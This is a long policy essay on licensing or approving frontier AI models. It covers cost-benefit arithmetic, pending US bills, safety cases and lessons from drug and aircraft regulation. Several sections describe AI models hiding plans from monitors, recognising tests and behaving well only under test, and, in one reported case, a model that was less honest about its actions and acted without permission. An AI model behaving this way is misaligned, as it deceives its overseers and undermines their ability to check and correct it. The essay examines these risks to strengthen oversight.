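Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not yet exist, but they do not call it impossible. The greatest obstacles, in their view, are enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Drug regulation also took decades to overcome its obstacles. The US law of 1906 only let officials inspect medicines and remove them after sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Lawmakers could similarly start with registration or reporting for AI and learn from the results.

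They also raise the best objection to this gradual approach, which is that society may not recover from the worst harms in time to learn from them. A compulsory waiting period in which reviewers have full access to the model would reasonably address both concerns. Reviewers would gain experience with every release and could still intervene before the public got the model. They would learn much less under free release with a stop order, because they would mainly see cases that had already gone wrong.

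### Four objections

Critics say that approval delays useful products, and that regulators will tend to delay them too long. An official who approves a harmful model may be questioned by a legislative committee, but if she holds back a model that would have helped doctors, the patients affected will probably never know. Carpenter and Ezell partly answer this objection by observing that most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments rather than the decision itself. A responsible developer would run many of those experiments anyway, and officials can start reading the results before the developer finishes. If a 60-day review begins 45 days before the planned launch, it delays the launch by 15 days. Published deadlines would also help, but only if the authority has enough staff to meet them.

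The industry's best-known cost estimate concerns differences between state laws, not the time a reviewer spends on a model. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

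Capture is a subtler problem. A regulator may depend on companies for its expertise, its fees and its staff's next jobs, and gradually come to see things their way. A captured regulator can be worse than none, because the public trusts its approval. But companies have even more influence where they write their own rules, as they largely do under the Illinois and California laws. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked that government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Whoever set them could still be captured, but publishing the reasons for each decision and collecting fees that don't depend on the result would make capture easier to spot and less rewarding.

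Approval can also protect the largest developers from competition. A $5 million review would take 0.5% of a $1 billion budget but 25% of a $20 million one. President Trump made a political version of this argument in September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when industry leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. Size thresholds and revenue-based fees deal with most of the direct cost, but a regulator may still be biased toward a market with few companies because it is convenient. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works partly because a small number of companies is easier to watch.

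The most serious objection to government approval, especially for a technology that answers people's questions about politics, is that a government could use its veto to punish a critic or shape what models say. China's political tests show how easily content control fits into an approval system. But the United States had no approval law in June 2026, when the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

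A government can therefore misuse older powers whether or not it has an approval law. A narrow law could reduce that risk by listing the permitted grounds and requiring written reasons. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to do this. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official acting in bad faith could still claim a different ground.

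### When a review pays for itself

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose a review costs society $2 billion in delay per model, catches 80% of dangerous models, and prevents a loss of $200 billion each time it catches one. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the review breaks even when:

*p* × 0.8 × $200 billion = $2 billion

*p* = 2 ÷ 160 = 1.25%

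The review is worthwhile if more than one model in 80 is dangerous. If developers release 20 covered models a year, that threshold is one dangerous model every four years.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even share of dangerous models |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| The review catches 40% instead of 80% | 2.5% |
| Delay costs $500 million | 0.31% |
| A dangerous release costs $20 billion | 12.5% |
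| A dangerous release costs $2 trillion | 0.125% |
| A dangerous release costs $1 billion | Never pays |

The last row matters because several American proposals count $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. A $2 billion review could not pay for itself at that level even if every model were dangerous. To break even at 1.25%, it could cost no more than $10 million. A long review before release makes sense only if the feared harm is far above $1 billion, or if most of the review happens while the developer is still working on the model.

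A shorter review may be worth less than a longer one, even though it costs less. Suppose the $2 billion is the cost of a 60-day delay. A 21-day review would then cost $700 million, but reviewers might have time to catch only 30% of dangerous models. The short review would break even if about 1.17% of models were dangerous, almost the same share as for the long review. If 5% were dangerous, the long review would gain an average of $6 billion per model and the short one $2.3 billion.

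The simple sum leaves out models that the authority blocks by mistake. Suppose it wrongly blocks 5% of safe models and each mistake costs $20 billion. The break-even share rises to 1.86%:

160*p* = 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 20

If 2 models in 100 were dangerous, the authority would on average block 1.6 of them and 4.9 of the 98 safe ones, so three quarters of the models it blocked would be safe. That could still be worthwhile, but it would be hard to defend to the developers, and it is a good reason to let them fix a model and apply again.

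The calculation also assumes that there would be no protection without a review. If a stop order after release would already prevent half of the loss, the review adds only half as much protection, and the break-even share doubles to 2.5%. A stop order prevents very little once anyone can download a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore strongest when the weights will be made public.

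Other omissions could strengthen or weaken the case for review. The prospect of a review may lead developers to test more carefully or to keep their best models for internal use. A review prevents less harm if a foreign company releases something equally dangerous. A developer's lost sales overstate the cost of delay when customers can buy from a competitor. The people who would benefit from an early release are often different from those a bad release would harm.

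The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Twenty releases without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a *p* as high as 14%. Showing that *p* was below 1.25% would take about 240 releases without a disaster, and by then the results from early models would be weak evidence about the latest ones. This is an example of what Carpenter and Ezell call deep uncertainty, so two people can agree on every other figure in the calculation and still disagree about whether a review is worth having.

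The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless make this kind of calculation a legal test. Under the U.S. House bill text, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The licensed verifiers who assess the biggest developers would have to apply that test without a reliable estimate of the probability.

### The American proposals

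In late November 2026, Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the bipartisan federal proposals had become law. The proposals rely on different forms of approval, and several use more than one.

| Proposal | Nearest form | Main term | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Notification, but voluntary | Up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | In effect |
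| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory government testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day for not complying | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Warner's July bill | Notification with a waiting period | Weights go to the National Security Agency 21 days before release | Not passed |
| AI Safety Board bill | Notification with a waiting period | 45 days' access before release | Not passed |
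| FRONTIER Act | Self-certification with audit, plus stop orders | Emergency suspension by the Secretary of Commerce | Not passed; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Senate leaders' draft | Duty of care, plus a power to block release | Developers show on request that they take reasonable precautions | Talks stalled in September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developer licences and approval of each model | Federal charter, with a pause until rules exist | Not passed |
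| Anthropic's draft | Free release subject to a stop order | A federal judge must agree first | A company's proposal |

The executive order gives the government no power to refuse a release, but officials may still be able to restrict one informally. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that, in the same month as the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill may treat such a request as an instruction, but it would not get the written reasons or right of appeal that a compulsory scheme would normally provide. Dario Amodei responded to the order by proposing compulsory third-party testing.

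A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for the most advanced systems, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Requiring participation is weaker than requiring a pass, but it would give officials the information they need to approve or refuse a model, and Congress could add a veto later, much as it did for medicines. The Office of Senator Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, has published a broader draft with a chapter containing a similar evaluation programme.

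Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed both bills with a waiting period. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), his July bill would create a public registry and fine a developer at least $100,000 for each day an undeclared model remained available. That minimum would hardly matter to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day. The bill's definition of a frontier model is better designed. The text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers models that perform well at tasks that seriously endanger national security or public health, and models that someone could modify to do so. It would therefore cover a small model distilled from a large one, which a compute threshold would miss.

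His later bill with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would set up an AI Safety Board with 45 days to examine a model, instead of 21. The extra time could be very useful, since officials given 21 days may spend many of them getting the model to run securely on their own computers.

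The FRONTIER Act would not generally require developers to get government approval for their models. The largest developers would publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, and outsiders would check their work. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only in an emergency and would have to justify the order at any hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, so if officials did nothing, the developer could go ahead with a model that had been suspended.

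Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to convince a judge before it can stop a model's use. Anthropic's approach protects developers better against political misuse, but a dangerous model stays in use while the government prepares its case. Officials would also need strong evidence about a system when the developer holds most of the records.

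The draft that Senate leaders discussed in September would divide the burden of proof. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to show that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable, which would determine how much the duty required. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By the end of September, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

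Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own outline in October. She wants independent auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her plan would come close to requiring approval of each model, with an auditor in place of the regulator. Her ideas have mattered more since the election because she could return as the committee's chair.

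Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their bill, as described in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, would permanently ban superintelligent systems, require federal charters for companies that build advanced AI, and require federal approval before any advanced model reaches the public. Work on the most powerful systems would stop until a new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, so any government delay would prolong the pause. A future administration that opposed AI development could cause such a delay by leaving posts empty, and a Congress that wanted to end the pause would have to pass another law or fund the department properly.

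The November elections changed which of these designs are likely to advance. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan released an outline on 19 November, but not the full text.

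In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and saw a chance to combine the FRONTIER Act with other AI bills for a floor vote in December, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats' new majorities are not enough to make law alone. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing uncertain because the President is a Republican. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. In September, Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules because he thinks existing powers are adequate. To override a veto with every member voting,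 Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

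## Setting the evidence an approval requires

Legislators who let an authority refuse a model also have to specify what evidence would satisfy the authority. They can base the standard on the risk of harm, what the model can do, or what the developer did while building it. That choice heavily affects who can check the evidence.

### Risk, capability and process

A risk threshold is a tolerated probability of a stated harm, such as a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 a year that a model helps someone kill more than 1,000 people. It addresses what the public cares about and leaves the developer free to choose how to meet it, but nobody can directly verify that a model meets it. An auditor can check the estimates behind the figure, but for an event that has never happened, two careful experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100.

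A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network without human help. An external auditor or government institute can check whether a model meets the threshold by repeating the test on the same version. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory rules based on capability thresholds, which OpenAI's own policy already uses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

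The policy had practical effects in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment (that its models act as people intend). But a capability threshold only determines when a developer needs safeguards, and someone must still judge whether they are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

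*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that a developer could cross only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator could run its own test on text that no developer had seen, but that test still wouldn't capture the gains from reasoning.

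A process standard covers what the developer did, for example whether it cut training off from the internet and had a person look at every alert within 30 minutes. An external auditor can verify this from a good audit trail and a few visits. But a developer can follow every step and still build a dangerous model. It makes sense to combine the process standard with a capability standard, using the model's measured capability to decide how demanding the process must be.

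### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that she sees no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on *p* rises to about 4.7/*n*, and supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 trials. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 240 releases needed to show that fewer than 1.25% of models are dangerous.

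Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions may be too high. At that rate, a service with 10 million sessions a day would have 1,000 failures daily, so a regulator should consider the expected volume when setting the limit.

AI tests also rarely meet the formula's assumption that trials are independent, because testers often reword the same scenario many times. If 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios with 100 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the result, the tester has effectively run 300 trials, and her limit is 1% rather than 0.01%. If the results within each scenario have a correlation of 0.5, she has the equivalent of about 594 trials and a limit of 0.5%. She needs some failures to estimate the correlation, so she can't do it from a clean record.

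Real use also differs from testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning in November that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Even small gaps in coverage matter at these rates. If the tests omit 1% of real sessions, and the model fails in 5% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit that 30,000 clean trials appeared to establish.

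The formula is least useful for misuse, because misusers look for the rare failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and software can make those attempts overnight. Anyone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and post it online. A regulator would learn more about misuse by giving a skilled team 500 hours to defeat the safeguards and recording how long it took.

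### The structure of a safety case

Since testing alone cannot establish a very low risk, a developer has to combine tests with other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that it could serve both companies and governments. Anthropic has sketched some safety cases for its models. It expects a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages and ideally to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, although a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible.

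The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the main claim is that a company's staff can use a new model without it secretly weakening the company's controls. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about this. The evidence and weaknesses in the table are illustrative.

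| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, scoring rules, saved checkpoints | A task the model could pass by disabling a check |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards it | Results from testers outside the training team | Signs that the model recognised the tests |
| The model never attempted it in internal use | Logs, alerts, records of how staff resolved them | Staff using the model through an unmonitored tool |
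| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Share of planted cases that the monitors caught | The model leaving its plan out of its written reasoning |

The third claim depends on the fourth. If the monitors catch only half of all attempts and the model made three, there is a 12.5% chance that they missed all three, and the safety case would then list no attempts.

Feakins and colleagues complain that some published templates for AI attach evidence directly to a claim without explaining how it supports the claim. In this example, the explanation for the second claim would have to cover how skilled the testers were, how long they had, and why their tests would have revealed a hidden tendency if the model had one.

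### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

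Much of the proposal is a process standard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would remove opportunities to cheat from their training tasks, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and monitor runs live. They would also track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds at which further training is blocked. The guidelines do not cover internal or public use of the models.

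According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. They would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. An individual veto is stronger than a committee vote, but everyone who holds one works for the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to public release. The company still signs off on the review itself, though a public authority could ask for the same documents.

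### Persuasive arguments for unsafe systems

Critics of safety cases say a capable team can assemble a persuasive argument for almost any conclusion. The team chooses the claims, evidence and wording, and usually knows which answer its employer wants. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, so he expects them to approve dangerous models. Vague standards would also let a regulator favour one company over another.

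In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod that failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his 2009 official review that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

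Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases can become "paper safety", but reply that a good one is written from the design stage until the system is retired, so that it records each hazard, what the developer did about it and what risk remains. A developer that starts writing just before release can only report that it found no problems. This is a good reply to the charge that safety cases distract from collecting evidence, but a team that wants a particular answer can still keep a biased record throughout.

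Outside review deals with that problem more directly. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were not capable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found important gaps in that argument and attributed them to the state of the field. It also raised the concern that published criticism would discourage developers from sharing safety cases. A law requiring developers to submit them would remove that concern.

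OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check some of its claims. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send six people for four months to assess the four claims in the table. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

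Regulators could make motivated arguments harder to write by requiring the developer to state, before testing, which results would defeat each claim, and could also pay a separate team to write the case against approval. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered such "risk cases" and rejected them, but those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Having both would at least give an overworked official something to compare the safety case with.

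Westover also objects that blocking dangerous releases comes too late, since a thief could steal the model or the methods first. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this objection because it applies during training. But it does nothing about a company whose methods are easy to steal but whose models pass every review.

No form of argument can settle how much risk to accept. British safety law uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, which would seem to rule out any release with even a negligible chance of causing one. They offer the principle as a way to ease that problem. But the principle normally leaves the decision with the operator, and most of the people a frontier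 model puts at risk are outside the company.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In a 2025 experiment, Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Anthropic reported the same year that about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from one automated audit included a remark that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

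Those models are now old, and there is little reason to think that newer ones are less capable of it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe such behaviour as a major practical challenge to safety testing. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo now assesses it directly, as it did in May for Meta's Muse Spark.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, fewer trials count as evidence of its normal behaviour. Suppose it recognises 90% of 30,000 tests and behaves well in all of those, however it normally behaves. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99%, the limit is 1 in 100. The true position may be worse, because the most dangerous scenarios are often the least realistic and so the easiest to recognise. A model may also recognise a test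 without writing that it has, so counting only written recognition may miss some cases.

A model's ability to recognize tests can also make a safety technique look better than it is. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo in which a training method cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. That work also found that the trained models mentioned more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests.

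A failed test is still valuable evidence. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model that behaves this way even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to behave better in ordinary use.

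Regulators should therefore give less weight to a passed test and look for evidence from situations where a model has more trouble telling that it is being tested, such as logs of months of internal work. Blocking levels like those OpenAI proposes would help as long as nobody trains the model to meet them, because penalising a model for writing "this looks like a test" would mostly teach it to stop writing that.

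### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Under aviation regulators' risk threshold, a failure that would probably destroy a large aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause it. Regulators based the figure on accident records. Serious accidents happened roughly once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which is about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of about one in a billion hours.

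Demonstrating that rate by flying would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, so regulators use a process standard that requires more checking the worse an error could be.

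The permitted failure rate thus depends on how severe someone judges the failure to be:

| Category | Permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

Boeing made a disastrous mistake in this judgement on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That classification allowed the fault to occur 10,000 times as often as one classed as catastrophic, and let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

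The FAA had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Late in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers told the US Transportation Department's inspector general they had not known about the change. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

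Between the two 737 MAX crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

The billion-hour target doesn't apply to AI. AI systems lack the known failure rates of aircraft parts, and attackers deliberately look for their weaknesses, whereas a bird hits a sensor by accident. Multiplying failure rates is also less reliable for AI. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the harm, but layers that run on similar models may share mistakes, as the two log screens might. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1 attack in 100, the combined miss rate could be close to 1 in 100 instead of 1 in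 10,000.

The lessons from these institutional failures apply well to AI approval. Whoever classifies the hazard decides how much evidence the developer needs, so someone independent should check the classification first. The developer should have to tell the approver about every late change to a safety function. If a safety case relies on a dispatcher noticing a bad ranking, the developer should test whether tired dispatchers notice one on a busy night. The regulator may have to delegate when most experts work for developers, but it needs enough staff of its own to repeat the most important judgements.

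### Approval with conditions

Regulators don't have to choose between refusing a system and approving it for everyone indefinitely. A health regulator could approve the ambulance service's call-ranking system on these conditions:

- **Users:** only two control rooms may use it, and a dispatcher sees every call.
- **Expiry:** the approval ends after 12 months unless the regulator renews it.
- **Monitoring:** the service sends the regulator weekly figures on waiting times by accent.
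- **Reopening:** the regulator reviews the approval if the gap between accents exceeds two places in the queue, if the model or its instructions change, or if a patient dies after a low ranking.
- **Suspension:** use stops automatically if the monitoring figures are more than a week late.

Limiting the number of users lets a regulator gather evidence before many people depend on the system. If the system ranks *n* calls without a serious error, its error rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the regulator then allows *k* times as many calls, it should expect at most 3*k* serious errors in the next stage, which is 30 for a tenfold expansion and 6 for a doubling. But going from 1,000 calls to a million takes about ten doublings, compared with three tenfold expansions. Expanding in stages works for errors that are individually tolerable and that somebody will notice. It can't justify exposing even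 a few people to a model that might help start a pandemic.

Expiry dates on approvals put the burden of producing new evidence on the developer. Drug companies completed fewer than a third of one group of promised follow-up studies, and they might have completed more if their approvals had lapsed without the studies. The regulator needs to stagger the dates, because if 20 renewals are due in the same month, it will be tempted to approve them without proper review.

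Triggers for a new audit should cover changes to a model's surroundings as well as to the model itself. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024) proposes a new audit whenever a developer wants to expand a system's affordances, meaning its resources and opportunities to affect the world. Internet access, a new tool or a much larger group of users would count. A model that is safe in a chat window can be dangerous once it has a company's passwords. The paper also notes that a new system prompt can change a system's capabilities enough to warrant another audit.

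None of these conditions can bind someone who has downloaded a model's weights, so a regulator asked to approve publishing the weights should assume from the start that the users will include hostile people with every available tool.

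## Who decides on society's behalf

Suppose tests show that the ambulance service's call-ranking system would save about 20 lives a year by getting crews to heart attacks sooner, but lead to about two deaths a year among callers whose accents it misjudges. Both figures are technical estimates that statisticians can check, but statisticians have no special knowledge of whether a net gain of 18 lives justifies a system whose victims nearly all come from one group. That is a political question about whether the risk is acceptable, and to whom.

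The two questions can't be fully separated, because a tester who reports only the total number of deaths has already decided that it doesn't matter who dies. Whoever makes the political decision should therefore say in advance which groups' results the testers must report.

In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. AI law could divide the work in a similar way, with a legislature setting the tolerated risk and an expert agency estimating each model's risk. But if the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the agency's estimate runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the estimate doesn't show whether the model is within the limit. The law therefore also has to specify whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt.

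### What each body is good at

| Body | Technical competence | Speed | Independence | Voice for people without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agency | High, if it can pay its staff | Weeks to months | Good from ministers, weaker from industry | Only if the law makes it count their losses |
| Minister | Borrowed from advisers | Hours to days | Low | Little |
| Legislature | Uneven | Months to years | Open to lobbying and party pressure | Indirect, through relatives and campaigners |
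| Court | Low on AI, high on fair procedure | Days for an urgent order, years for a full case | High | Good, if the law lets them sue |
| Citizens' assembly | Low at first, better after briefing | Months | High, if the organisers are neutral | Can include teenagers and foreign residents |
| Referendum | Low | Months | Open to expensive campaigns | None |
| International body | Can recruit worldwide | Usually years | Depends on its strongest members | Foreigners, through their governments |

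The United States already has part of an expert agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It can estimate risks, but the agreements are voluntary. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warns that a full approval agency could end up doing "check-box certification" and distract from existing regulators' powers.

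Verma and colleagues want their proposed US agency to have the kind of independence the Federal Reserve has. The President would nominate its review board, both houses of Congress would confirm the members, and they would serve two to four years. Those terms are too short to secure that independence, because one president could replace the entire board. Federal Reserve governors serve up to 14 years.

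Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk to tolerate, because voters can remove their members, but they are slow and territorial. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI caucus that intends to assess incidents quickly and advise Congress. The caucus may improve Congress's expertise, but it can't make decisions on Congress's behalf.

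A minister is better placed to act in an emergency, when waiting a week could be worse than making a mistake. Courts are good at checking whether an official followed the law but bad at choosing how much risk a country should run.

Citizens' assemblies, made up of ordinary people chosen by lottery and briefed by experts, work best when combined with a body that has authority. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted to repeal the ban. The process took about a year and a half, which is fast enough for setting a national limit on AI risk but too slow for reviewing 20 models a year.

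### Two earlier attempts

The EU has long separated the technical question from the political one when regulating genetically modified crops. Its food safety authority estimates the risk, and the member states then vote on whether to allow the crop. Approval and rejection both require a qualified majority, which is now at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the population. Abstaining therefore makes either result harder to reach.

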